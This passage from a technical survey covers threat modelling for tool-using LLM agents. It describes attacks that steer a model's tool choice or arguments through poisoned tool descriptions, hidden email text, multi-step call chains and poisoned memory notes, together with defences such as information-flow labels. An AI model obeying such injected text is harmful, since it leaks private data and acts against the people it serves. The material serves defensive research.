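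The general form of such a model is a Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, the possible moves between them, and a list of the facts true in each state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying agents, gives `authenticated`, `pii_exposed` (personal information has leaked) and `budget_exceeded` as examples of useful facts.

A fact can also record how far the agent has got with a rule. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks workflows against rules such as "after drafting an email, get a human review before drafting another". That rule needs three states: no review due, review due, and rule broken. Agentproof pairs each step of the workflow with each state of the rule and searches the combinations for one where the rule is broken. The number of combinations is at most the number of steps times the number of rule states, and the largest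 search in the paper's tests covered 24 combinations.

### Documents, code and traces

An analyst drawing a real agent has to find out which moves it can make. This information can come from design documents, source code or traces (records of past runs), but each of these leaves something out.

Design documents are the best source for what the builders intended, including rules that no program enforces, such as a manager's approval for large refunds. But they may not match the software. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and gives outdated documentation and incomplete disclosure as innocent explanations. If the code behind `open_page` also saved each page to a shared folder but the description omitted this, an analyst working from the description would miss that move.

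An analysis of an agent's source code has to include every move the code allows, because the code doesn't show which moves the language model will choose. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a research agent can search the web or hand over to a second agent, which can send email after an approval. Their tool, AgentFlow, draws all of these possibilities. Agentproof has the same limitation. It explores every route through a workflow, including routes that the conditions at a branch would rule out, and Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

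Code analysis can also miss moves that exist. Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent programs from GitHub to find places where text in a prompt could reach the arguments of a sensitive tool. It flagged 238 programs. The researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real, but AgentFlow overestimated the danger of the tool it led to, such as a read-only database query. The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warnings, and found 9 missed risks. The causes included tools that the program attaches only at runtime and developers' own wrappers.

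Traces avoid the problem of imaginary moves, because they record only what happened. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn traces into a graph by reducing each message to a short label, such as the name of the tool it called. The graph has a starting state and one state for each label. An arrow runs from one state to another if the second label ever came directly after the first. On twelve public datasets, this method produced graphs of 7 to 43 states, each in under a second.

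These graphs accounted for nearly every step in runs that Cho and colleagues had held back. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a single graph built from four language models' traces matched each model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's paths more than the language model does, at least on those tasks. If so, a security team could keep most of its graph when it changed models.

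Traces are limited because they contain only what has already occurred. Van der Aalst points out in *Discovering Directly-Follows Complete Petri Nets From Event Data* that such records provide only positive examples. They don't show whether the program forbids a missing move or the move just hasn't come up yet. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues faced this problem when estimating how likely each move was, because sparse data made some reachable states look unreachable. They corrected for it by giving every valid move a small probability, even if no trace contained it.

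Capturing rare moves also takes many traces. Cho and colleagues prove that if each of $r$ moves appears in at least a fraction $p$ of traces, then $\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$ independent traces will contain all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a coding agent with 51 moves, each appearing in at least 1% of traces, the formula gives about 693 traces for 95% confidence. If the rarest move appeared in one trace out of 10,000, it would give about 69,000. Both figures assume that future runs resemble past ones, and an attacker has good reason to make them differ.

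Cho and colleagues designed their method for prediction tasks, and two details make it less suitable for threat modelling. It discards most moves that occurred only once, but a single strange move may be the one a security team needs to see. Each state also records only the latest action, so after `query_customers` the assistant would be in the same state whether or not it had read a stranger's email.

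Code is probably the best starting point for a threat model, since an extra move adds some review time while a missing one can hide an attack. Xavier and colleagues give a small example. They generated ten random traces for each of 18 workflows they had written. In one workflow, none of the traces took a path on which a human review was missing, but a search of the graph found that path.

Traces are still useful for checking the graph extracted from the code. If a trace contains a move that isn't in the graph, the extraction was incomplete. If the code allows a move that never appears in months of ordinary work, the company may be able to remove it with little disruption.

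### AgentSecGraph

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, extracts much of the record for a decision point directly from code. Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, works backwards from the operations that could do damage:

1. It searches the code for operations with a possible effect on security, such as running a command, writing a file or contacting a network service. Cui calls these candidates.
2. It recognises how common agent frameworks declare their tools, which reveals the function parameters that an agent can fill in.
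3. It traces the values that each candidate uses back through the nearby code, looking for one of those parameters or another outside source.
4. It looks for possible guards, such as a list of permitted values, an authentication check or a limit on file paths.
5. It produces a small graph for each candidate. The links have names such as `may_data_depend_on` and `may_guard`, because the code is evidence of a possible influence or protection and not proof of one.

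Cui illustrates the purpose with three tools that run the same command. In the first, the agent's input goes straight into the command. In the second, the code replaces the input with a fixed value before the command runs, so the agent's input never reaches it. The third compares the input with a list of permitted values before passing it on. A scanner that looked only for dangerous commands would treat all three alike.

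Likewise, if the code for `send_email` passes the recipient's address from the language model to the mail server unchanged, AgentSecGraph should find a dependency and no guard. Fixing the recipient as the employee's own address would remove the dependency for that argument, along with the easiest way to steal the customer list.

Cui ran the tool on 67 public agent repositories with 37,542 source files. It took 51 minutes on a laptop and found 23,866 candidates.

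| What AgentSecGraph recovered | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency on a recognised source | 9,821 | 41.15% |
| A possible guard | 3,075 | 12.88% |
| Evidence specific to an agent framework | 749 | 3.14% |
| The privileges the operation runs with | 0 | 0% |

Cui stresses that these are not counts of vulnerabilities. In a separate exercise, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 of the repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that made them acceptable under the conditions tested. The 22 were not a random sample, so the proportions can't be generalised to the rest, but the results suggest that a path from an agent's input to a powerful operation is often intentional.

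AgentSecGraph found a dependency for 84% of the operations that write files, but for only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser operations. It traces values only locally, and less thoroughly in JavaScript and TypeScript than in Python, so a dependency may still exist where the tool finds none. It would be less useful for an assistant that works mainly through outside services than for one that works on files.

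Cui also measured how much security-relevant context the graphs preserve, using nine cases with independent evidence. The full graph kept 91.1% of the context, compared with 40.0% for a simplified graph and 20.0% for the operation alone. Only the full graph showed any of the five guards, and it showed all of them. This result is weaker than it looks because Cui made the reduced versions by removing source and guard information. The comparison shows that this information makes up much of the relevant context, but it doesn't test whether people find more vulnerabilities with it.

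An analyst still has to fill in the whole authority column, because the code often doesn't reveal which account a company will run the program under. AgentSecGraph assigns each operation a general type of effect but doesn't record whether anyone can undo that effect. It also draws a separate graph for each operation, so the analyst would have to add the finance assistant's database query and outgoing email to the loop.

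### When any tool can follow any other

One objection is that a fully autonomous agent can call any tool after any other, so a graph of its moves has every possible arrow and rules nothing out. Researchers who reconstruct workflows from event logs call such a graph a flower model, which fits every record perfectly because it allows any sequence of steps. Cho and colleagues report that standard methods from that field tend to produce flower models from agents' traces.

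The objection is correct about a graph whose states are only tool names. For the finance assistant, that graph has five states and 25 arrows, and all 19,530 sequences are legal. The objection is also largely correct about the four-state model when the assistant has no restrictions. Every tool is then available in every state, and the main conclusion is that a stranger's text could cause private data to leave the company, which an analyst could have worked out from the list of tools.

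One response is to draw fewer arrows. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes tool graphs with an arrow only where one tool's output can serve as another's input. This helps an agent choose among many tools, but it does little for security when the tools exchange text, because an email tool can take almost any text as the body of a message.

The four-state model becomes informative once the company adds a control. Suppose the program requires the employee to approve every `send_email` and `open_page` call made in the state "Both". The graph of tool names would still have all 25 arrows, since each pair of calls could still occur without approval in some other state. But in the four-state model, two of the 20 moves would require approval.

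Xavier and colleagues test such a control by deleting every human approval from the graph and searching again from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, there is a way around the approval. Here the search would find no unapproved route of any length to either call in the state "Both", provided that saved notes carry their state into later tasks. The model can't show whether the employee will read the email before approving it.

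Real agents are also less free than the objection implies. In Cho and colleagues' data, knowing an agent's previous action removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about its next one. When they shuffled the steps in traces from the eight datasets they tested, the graphs rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled traces. But these regularities only describe what the model usually does, and prompt injection works by getting it to do something else. A missing arrow therefore rules out a step during an attack if the program refuses the call, but not necessarily if the model has just never made that choice.

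## How an agent picks a tool, and how the choice can be steered

When the program allows every tool, the model's choice depends on the text it receives. That text includes a description of each tool, provided by the tool's supplier.

### How a tool reaches the model

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a tool's definition includes an input schema that lists the tool's arguments and their types. For `send_email`, the schema might list a recipient, a subject and a body, all text. A schema can restrict an argument to a few permitted values, but if it only requires the recipient to be text, it will accept any address.

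The agent's program collects the tool definitions from each connected server and adds them to the prompt. The list of tools can change later. Tool names only need to be unique within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that the program add a prefix to tell them apart.

Loading every tool definition soon uses a lot of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads). Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, estimates that the definitions from a typical set of five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before any work begins. It also warns that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when there are more than 30 to 50 tools. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) measured a similar drop in accuracy, from 81.7% with 10 tools to 62.5% with 40.

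Agents with many tools therefore search first. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others. When it needs another tool, it writes a query and gets back up to five matches by default. The search covers tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, which converts the task and each tool's documentation into vectors and keeps the $k$ tools whose vectors are closest to the task's. These vectors are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings.

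When an agent has to search for a tool, that tool is an option at a decision point only if the search finds it. Anthropic advises developers to write tool descriptions with keywords that match how users describe their tasks, so that the search finds the right tools. The author of a malicious tool can use the same kind of keywords to make the search more likely to find it.

### How the model fills in the call

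The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. Let $H_t$ be the history at step $t$, as before, and $D_t$ the tool definitions in the context. The probability that the model calls tool $f$ with arguments $a$ is

$$P(f, a \mid H_t, D_t) = P(f \mid H_t, D_t)\,P(a \mid f, H_t, D_t)$$

The model first chooses a tool and then chooses the arguments for it. Both choices depend on every tool definition in the context, including those of tools the model never calls, so the description of one tool can change how the model uses another.

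To answer a billing question, the model might copy the customer's name from the email into the argument of `query_customers`. Nothing authenticates the name. *ToFu* (2026), which uses tool descriptions to guide automated testing, therefore treats every argument a model writes as untrusted when the tool runs.

### Which tools are on offer

An attacker who wants the agent to use a malicious tool must first get it into the agent's collection. One way is to publish it in a public marketplace. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw, including password stealers that posed as trading bots. Another is to offer a harmless tool and change its description after people have approved it.

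In a large collection, the search also has to return a tool before the agent can pick it. Shi and colleagues tested this with ToolHijacker, a method for writing a malicious tool's documentation. They assumed the attacker can't see the real collection, search system or model, and tunes the text against stand-ins. They planted one such tool among 9,650 genuine ones and tried 700 requests, with 100 wordings for each of seven tasks. The search returned the planted tool in its top five results 95% of the time with one version of ToolHijacker and 97% with the other.

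The model may not choose a tool even when the search returns it. ToolHijacker writes a tool description in two parts, one aimed at the search and one at the model. In a test on a single task, the search always returned a tool whose description had only the first part, but the model chose it at most 5% of the time. With both parts, the model chose it at least 95% of the time.

### Which tool the model chooses

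In the experiment with 9,650 tools, the eight models that Shi and colleagues tested chose the planted tool for 70% to 96% of requests. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the newer GPT-5 did no better. When Dai and colleagues tried ToolHijacker on it, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on one set of tasks and 89% on another.

Their own attack starts from a genuine tool's description and rewrites it until a stand-in model prefers the malicious copy, while keeping the wording natural. With ten tools to choose from, GPT-5 picked the copy in 92% and 90% of tests on the same two sets. The average across four models not used in the tuning was 82%.

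The copy appears to do the same job as the original, so a model that chose evenly between them would pick the copy about half the time without any attack. The attack's effect is probably closer to the increase from 50% to 82%. Dai and colleagues built no working malicious tools, so they measured which tool the model chose, not any harm that might follow.

Reading tool descriptions is a weak defence against carefully worded malicious ones. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank six descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). Genuine descriptions had an average rank of 4.03, and the researchers' own malicious ones averaged 4.00. ToolHijacker's averaged 2.68 because they bluntly demanded that the tool be selected.

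Simpler methods can work too. In *MCPXKIT* (2025), describing a tool as the "best" option succeeded in more than 70% of trials, though each case had only ten trials. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes attacks that use look-alike names, which could lead a model to call a malicious tool instead of a trusted one.

### What arguments the model supplies

An attacker doesn't need the agent to choose a malicious tool if a trusted tool can do the damage. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers and added a tool whose description contained a false rule about the other tools. One rule requires all outgoing email to go through a particular address, so the model changes the recipient when it calls the genuine email tool. The planted tool never runs, and a reviewer who tested only its behaviour would find nothing wrong.

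The benchmark has 1,348 cases, some of which are designed to trigger an extra call, such as one that reads a private file, instead of changing an argument. Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini, carried out 72.8% of them. No model explicitly refused more than 3% of the time, so many attacks may have failed because the model ignored the rule, not because it recognised the danger.

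Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. In their attack, a tool's description makes the model put the attacker's value into one of that tool's arguments. They counted an attack as successful only if none of five detectors flagged the description. Averaged over six models, the success rate was 94% on one set of tasks, 82% on a second and 64% on tasks from MCPTox.

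Dai and colleagues attribute the lower rate on MCPTox to its requests, which state the correct value, such as the path of the file to read. If they are right, users could protect themselves by naming a recipient in full. But much of the gap between MCPTox and the other two sets came from the detectors, which flagged 19% of the malicious descriptions for MCPTox and none for the others. In the results without detectors, which they report for one model, the attack succeeded on 88% of the MCPTox tasks, compared with 94% and 100% on the other sets, so the protection from stating the value looks smaller.

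### In what order the calls happen

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 attacks from chains of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless. In one chain, a user asks an agent to compress an important document and then delete the original, since the archive contains a copy. The user next asks the agent to clear out old archives, and it deletes the only remaining copy.

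Software planned each chain and tested it in a simulated environment. Li and colleagues then gave each of eight models a conversation in which the early steps were already done. An attacking model had up to three turns to get the agent to take the last step. It succeeded 80% of the time on the first turn and 91% by the third.

The order of the calls probably explains only part of this success. In 390 of the cases, asking once for just the final step, with no earlier conversation, worked 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the full attack. Some of that difference may come from the extra turns. The attacks worked less well on real MCP tools, where the attacker had to discover what the system contained. On 32 tasks with GPT-4.1, prepared chains succeeded 35.5% of the time and improvised attacks 12.5%.

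The attacker in these experiments is the user, and Li and colleagues left attacks through emails or web pages to future work. Still, Microsoft reports a similar pattern from a year of testing deployed agents. Its testers got past human approval partly by escalating gradually, so that no single step clearly called for review. Microsoft considers this highly effective and hard to detect, but doesn't give success rates.

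### Why permission for each tool isn't enough

A permission check normally decides whether an account may make a call. The finance assistant passes this check at every step of the theft, because it is allowed to read the inbox, query the customer database and send email. In the archive example, deleting the archive is harmless while the original document exists but destructive once the original is gone. The call and its arguments are the same either way, so a check based only on the call can't distinguish the two cases.

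In a post about tool labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) argue that the risk of using a tool such as `search_emails` depends on the whole session, not just on the tool itself, because people often combine tools from several servers. They use Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, takes in text that strangers may have written, and can send information out. The finance assistant meets all three conditions in the "Both" state of the four-state model.

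MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. Accurate hints would mark both `read_inbox` and `query_customers` as read-only, and a program might reasonably approve read-only calls without asking anyone. Yet the two calls are dangerous in combination, because together they are enough to reach the state "Both".

The servers can't easily notice this. A server that holds the customer database receives a query, but not the email that led to it. Under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, no protocol-level session connects one request to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The program around the model handles every call and result, so it is the natural place to check the sequence.

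Finer permissions would partly solve the problem. Limiting `send_email` to the employee's own address would stop theft by email, but the accounts department has to write to customers, so the company can't remove that capability entirely. Restricting which calls may follow which has to be done in the system's design.

Asking the model to watch the sequence is less reliable. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the possible harms and benefits before each call, taking the whole conversation into account. The instruction lowered the attack's success rate on the first turn from 87% to 59%, but by the third turn the rate was 87%, compared with 93% without the instruction.

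### What to ask about the finance assistant

A reviewer can begin by asking who writes the tool definitions and who can change them. The company's developers wrote all five definitions, and the program loads them all every time, so outsiders can't influence which tools the model is offered. That would change if the company added an outside supplier's currency converter. In an attack like those Wang and colleagues tested on MCP servers, the converter's description could affect how the model uses `send_email`, even if the assistant never converts any currency.

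The developers and the employee can write the text that determines whether the agent calls `query_customers` or `send_email`, and so can anyone whose words reach its context through an email, a web page, a customer record or a saved note.

A customer's question is a good reason to look up an invoice, so the reviewer shouldn't try to reduce this list to the developers and the employee. A better test is what the employee has authorised the outside text to determine. An example from He and colleagues is a user who asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's language may determine which of the two gets the email, but nothing on the page has the authority to add Carol. Similarly, a billing email can justify looking up its sender's account, but not anyone else's.

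Finally, who supplies the recipient's address? The employee typed "answer today's billing questions" and named nobody, so the model has to find an address in its context:

| Where the address could come from | Who controls it | Has the employee authorised its use? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | The employee | Yes, but this request contains no address |
| The sender line of an email | The sender, who may have forged it | Yes, for a reply to that email |
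| The customer's database record | The company, often using details from the customer | Yes, for that customer's own account |
| The body of an email, including hidden text | Whoever wrote the email | No |
| A web page | The site's owner | No |
| A saved note | Anyone whose text influenced the earlier task | Only if the employee asked the assistant to save that address for this purpose |

`send_email` accepts an address from any of these sources. The call contains only the address, so a reviewer reading the log can't tell whether the model took it from the customer's record or from a hidden line in a stranger's email.

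## Trust boundaries that move with what the agent has read

Suppose the employee asks the finance assistant to tell a supplier that the office is closed on Friday. If there are no saved notes and the assistant calls `send_email` first, only the employee and the developers have influenced that call, and the context holds nothing private. If the assistant has already read the hostile invoice email and looked up a customer, a call to the same tool could send customer data to a stranger. Both calls follow the same arrow out of the same process on the data-flow diagram, so a boundary around that process applies equally to both. This holds for every meaning of "trust boundary" that Sion and colleagues found.

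Alternatively, the program can attach trust to data instead of places. It labels each piece of text on arrival, keeps a running label for the whole context, and checks that label before allowing a tool call.

### Two labels and how they combine

This technique, information-flow control, is much older than AI agents. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels:

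- The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". Data is untrusted if an attacker could have written or altered it.
- The confidentiality label is "public" or "private".

Let $\ell(x)$ be the pair of labels on $x$. As before, $H_t$ is the history at step $t$, $A_t$ the model's action and $O_t$ the result. The symbol $\sqcup$, called a join, takes the lower trust and the higher secrecy of two pairs. The basic rules are

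$$\ell(A_t) = \ell(H_t), \qquad \ell(H_{t+1}) = \ell(H_t) \sqcup \ell(O_t)$$

The agent's context takes the lowest trust label of anything the agent has read, and each choice takes the label of the context it is based on. Once the agent reads an untrusted email, its context stays untrusted for the rest of the task.

A more detailed confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and joining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. Suppose the accounts staff and customer A may read A's record, and the staff and customer B may read B's. After reading only A's record, the assistant can write to A without leaking anything, but once it has also read B's, only the staff may see its context.

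FIDES checks these labels against two policies. The trusted-action policy permits a call only if the context and the arguments are trusted. The permitted-flow policy permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool that sends data run if it satisfies either policy.

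### The finance assistant's four states

If outsiders may read only public data, the either-or rule gives one answer for each state in the four-state model:

| State | Is the context trusted? | May an outsider read everything in it? | `send_email` to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Untrusted | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Private | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Both | No | No | Needs approval |

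In the invoice attack, `read_inbox` takes the assistant from "Clean" to "Untrusted", `query_customers` takes it to "Both", and the program stops the email.

To count the dangerous sequences, an analyst can add a fifth state for paths that have already sent an email from "Both". A path that enters this state never leaves it. Starting with clean memory, the count is:

| Calls in the sequence | Possible sequences | Sequences with a send in "Both" |
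|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 125 | 4 |
| 4 | 625 | 58 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 536 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 4,034 |
| Total | 19,530 | 4,632 |

The four shortest sequences read an email or a web page and query the customer database, in either order, and then send. Page requests can also leak data, and counting `open_page` calls made in "Both" raises the total to 7,624. These numbers describe what the program permits, not how often an attack would happen. The 4,632 also include harmless cases, such as an honest reply to a billing question.

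The rule is meant to prevent data theft, so it allows some other harms. In the "Untrusted" state, a stranger's email could still make the assistant send a customer a fake payment demand in the employee's name, because the demand requires no private data. A company worried about this could require a trusted context for sending any email, but then each reply written after reading the inbox would need approval.

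*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) measured how the either-or rule affects task completion and approval requests. Flowsh is a command line for agents that tracks the labels of the files and web servers each command uses. The researchers wrote 17 office tasks and ran each three times with the model GPT-6.2 Sol. The agent completed all 24 runs of tasks whose data fell in the first three states, without asking for approval. On tasks that needed both untrusted and private data, it completed 21 of 27 runs, with about 2.5 approval requests per completed run. When nobody was available to approve requests, it completed 6 of 27. The finance assistant would face most of this disruption, because answering billing questions puts it in the "Both" state.

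### Notes that outlive the task

Suppose the hostile email leads the assistant to save a note giving a new address for a customer's statements. Two weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to send that customer a statement. The new context contains the employee's request, the note and the customer's record, but not the email. If the program treats the note as trusted, the assistant is in "Private" and the statement is sent to the new address.

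To prevent this, the program must save the context's label with the note and apply it to any later task that loads the note. The second task then starts in "Untrusted", and a single database query takes it to "Both". Of the 19,530 sequences that start in "Untrusted", 6,333 contain a dangerous send, and the shortest of these has two calls.

The label must also stay attached when the agent rewrites what it has read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent can "launder" a web page by summarising it in a note that reads like its own harmless memory. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, point out that a digital signature doesn't help, since the agent really did write the note. They also say that FIDES doesn't carry its labels through this step into stored memory. Flowsh keeps labels between sessions by storing them with its files.

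Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested saved notes in a simulated back office much like the finance assistant's. Each run had 60 sessions. Some documents contained planted items, such as a false payment account, and a later request depended on the same subject. Six models each faced 150 planted items, first with no labels, then with labels that the model could see, and finally with labels that the program enforced. The table gives the share of items that later caused a wrong action:

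| Model | No labels | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The planted texts were fixed templates that weren't designed to get around the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often against labels that were shown but not enforced. With enforcement on and nobody attacking, every model handled 86% of requests correctly on its own, down from between 89% and 100% with no labels.

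### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a short form of the test that needs no labels. It asks whether one agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because that combination makes the agent's data easy to steal. In the finance assistant, `query_customers` provides private data, `read_inbox` provides untrusted content, and `send_email` provides external communication. `open_page` provides both untrusted content and a way to send data out.

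Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid the trifecta altogether. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

An agent can have all three capabilities with only two tools. Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads the logs of failed software builds and posts a summary on a public page. An attacker hides an instruction in the description of a proposed code change, asking for every password and key in the logs. The agent posts them, using tools that work as designed and that it has permission to use.

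Snyk also describes Meta's Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should never combine untrusted input, sensitive access and the ability to change something. That last condition is broader than external communication, so the rule also covers an attack that deletes customer records without stealing them.

The trifecta is quick to check, but it depends only on which tools the agent has, not the order in which it uses them. The finance assistant therefore fails the test before it takes a step, even though 14,898 of its possible sequences contain no dangerous email.

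Toxic-flow analysis automates a similar check and applies it to sequences of actions. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way of sending that data out. Invariant Labs (2025), Snyk's research division, released a preview of the technique in a scanner called MCP-scan. The analysis builds a graph of possible tool sequences and records properties such as how trusted or sensitive each step is and whether a tool could send data out. It then scores the dangerous sequences before the agent runs, and can add data from live use.

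For the finance assistant, such a graph should reveal the route from `read_inbox` through `query_customers` to `send_email`. Invariant Labs gave no detection or false-alarm rates in its announcement, so it is hard to judge how well the scanner would work on a large collection of tools. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls this analysis a primary technique for examining agents, but places it in the consultancy's "Assess" category, for ideas worth exploring.

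### What the data-flow diagram can still do

In their pilot study, Faily and Scandariato traced taint without changing the diagram. They used "taint" to mean doubt about data caused by human error or an unresolved fault, not text from an attacker. Their software starts at each external entity, follows the arrows to list every chain of flows, and compares these chains with the separate models of users and requirements.

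The study concerned a technician updating the software on remote monitoring equipment at a water company. The diagram's seven flows formed five chains. Four chains were tainted because an overworked technician might make a mistake. One of the four also had a problem because nobody had resolved what should happen if an alarm wasn't sent. The specification was small, and the researchers left a detailed evaluation of larger ones to future work.

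An analyst can trace an attacker's text in the same way. On the finance assistant's diagram, the arrows run from outside correspondents to the mailbox, then to the agent program, and from there to every other element. The diagram is therefore a good place to record which sources are untrusted or private. But the trace reaches the whole system, and only the four-state model shows when a particular call becomes dangerous.

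### How FIDES keeps the context clean

Under the basic rules, reading one email restricts the rest of the task. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model, an idea that it shares with CaMeL, another defence against prompt injection. The finance assistant could use it as follows:

1. The program runs `read_inbox` and stores the body of each email in a variable. The main model sees only the variable's name, so its context stays trusted.
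2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the email contains a billing question. The program restricts the answer to yes or no. The answer comes from untrusted text, but a policy can accept it because one bit is unlikely to carry an instruction.
3. The second model extracts the customer's name into another variable. The main model can pass this to `query_customers` without reading it.
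4. Before each call, the program checks the label of the decision and the label of each argument separately.

The hostile email could still trick the second model into extracting the wrong customer's name, so a company might require the name argument to be trusted as well. If the main model has to read the email directly, its context becomes untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With label checks switched on, none succeeded against either. (AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three against FIDES, which the researchers examined and rejected.) The checks made a large difference to how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

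| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel because many travel tools can run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o sometimes handled the variables badly. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure to 68%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file and the policy doesn't allow payments based on untrusted files.

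This protection depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company labelling its own data wouldn't have that information. If the labels are correct, the protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes after reading a planted text. With no approvals available, all 40 attack runs failed.

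### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels only get worse during a task, and realistic labels do so quickly. If the finance assistant cautiously labels emails and customer records as both untrusted and private, one call to `read_inbox` moves the assistant straight to "Both". The number of sequences with a dangerous send then rises from 4,632 to 9,702, about half of the total. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same effect in long-term memory, where simply joining the labels marks a whole session untrusted and secret and makes most of its memory unusable.

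Lists of readers alone don't solve the problem. The employee asked for answers to all of today's billing questions. Once the assistant has read a second customer's record, neither customer is allowed to see everything in the context. Every further reply would need approval unless the program started a fresh context for each email.

Merging notes can make the user's own words untrusted. In Motwani's experiment, when labels were visible but not enforced, the program merged notes on the same subject and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. Gemini 3.8 Flash then completed 70% of ordinary requests without involving the user, compared with 100% without labels. When labels were enforced, the program kept trusted and untrusted notes separate, and the completion rate was 86%.

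### Who may remove a label

Some untrusted data is correct and necessary, so somebody needs the authority to change its label. Changing a label from untrusted to trusted is called endorsement, and changing one from private to public is called declassification.

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask the user to endorse a piece of data. In their example, an email contains ten tasks that each need a trusted context, so one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. With the o4-mini model on AgentDojo, Prudentia averaged 19.2 human interventions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). The researchers left out declassification because whether someone should release private data depends on the situation, which they thought approving each call captured better.

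Endorsement is risky when the user can't see everything they are endorsing. An employee who endorsed the hostile invoice email would see only a normal question, but would also endorse the white text beneath it. *PerMIT* (2026) has a stricter rule. The program displays the stored text and, if the user confirms it, copies exactly what it displayed into a new trusted note. The original stays untrusted. This would protect the employee as long as the display made hidden text visible.

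People also approve too readily. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users accept about 93% of permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the bad requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time even with enforced labels. Kim and colleagues assumed a perfect approver in their tests with approvals. They say nobody has yet shown whether information about labels helps people decide better.

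### Whether the text influenced the model

An untrusted label means that an attacker's text could have affected a choice, not that it did. Even if the assistant ignores the hidden instruction and writes an honest reply, the reply is still labelled untrusted. Costa and colleagues accept this caution because they can't trace exactly which parts of the input a language model used.

In the other direction, their guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant opened a supplier's web page only when a customer was behind on payments, the supplier could infer the late payment from the visit alone.

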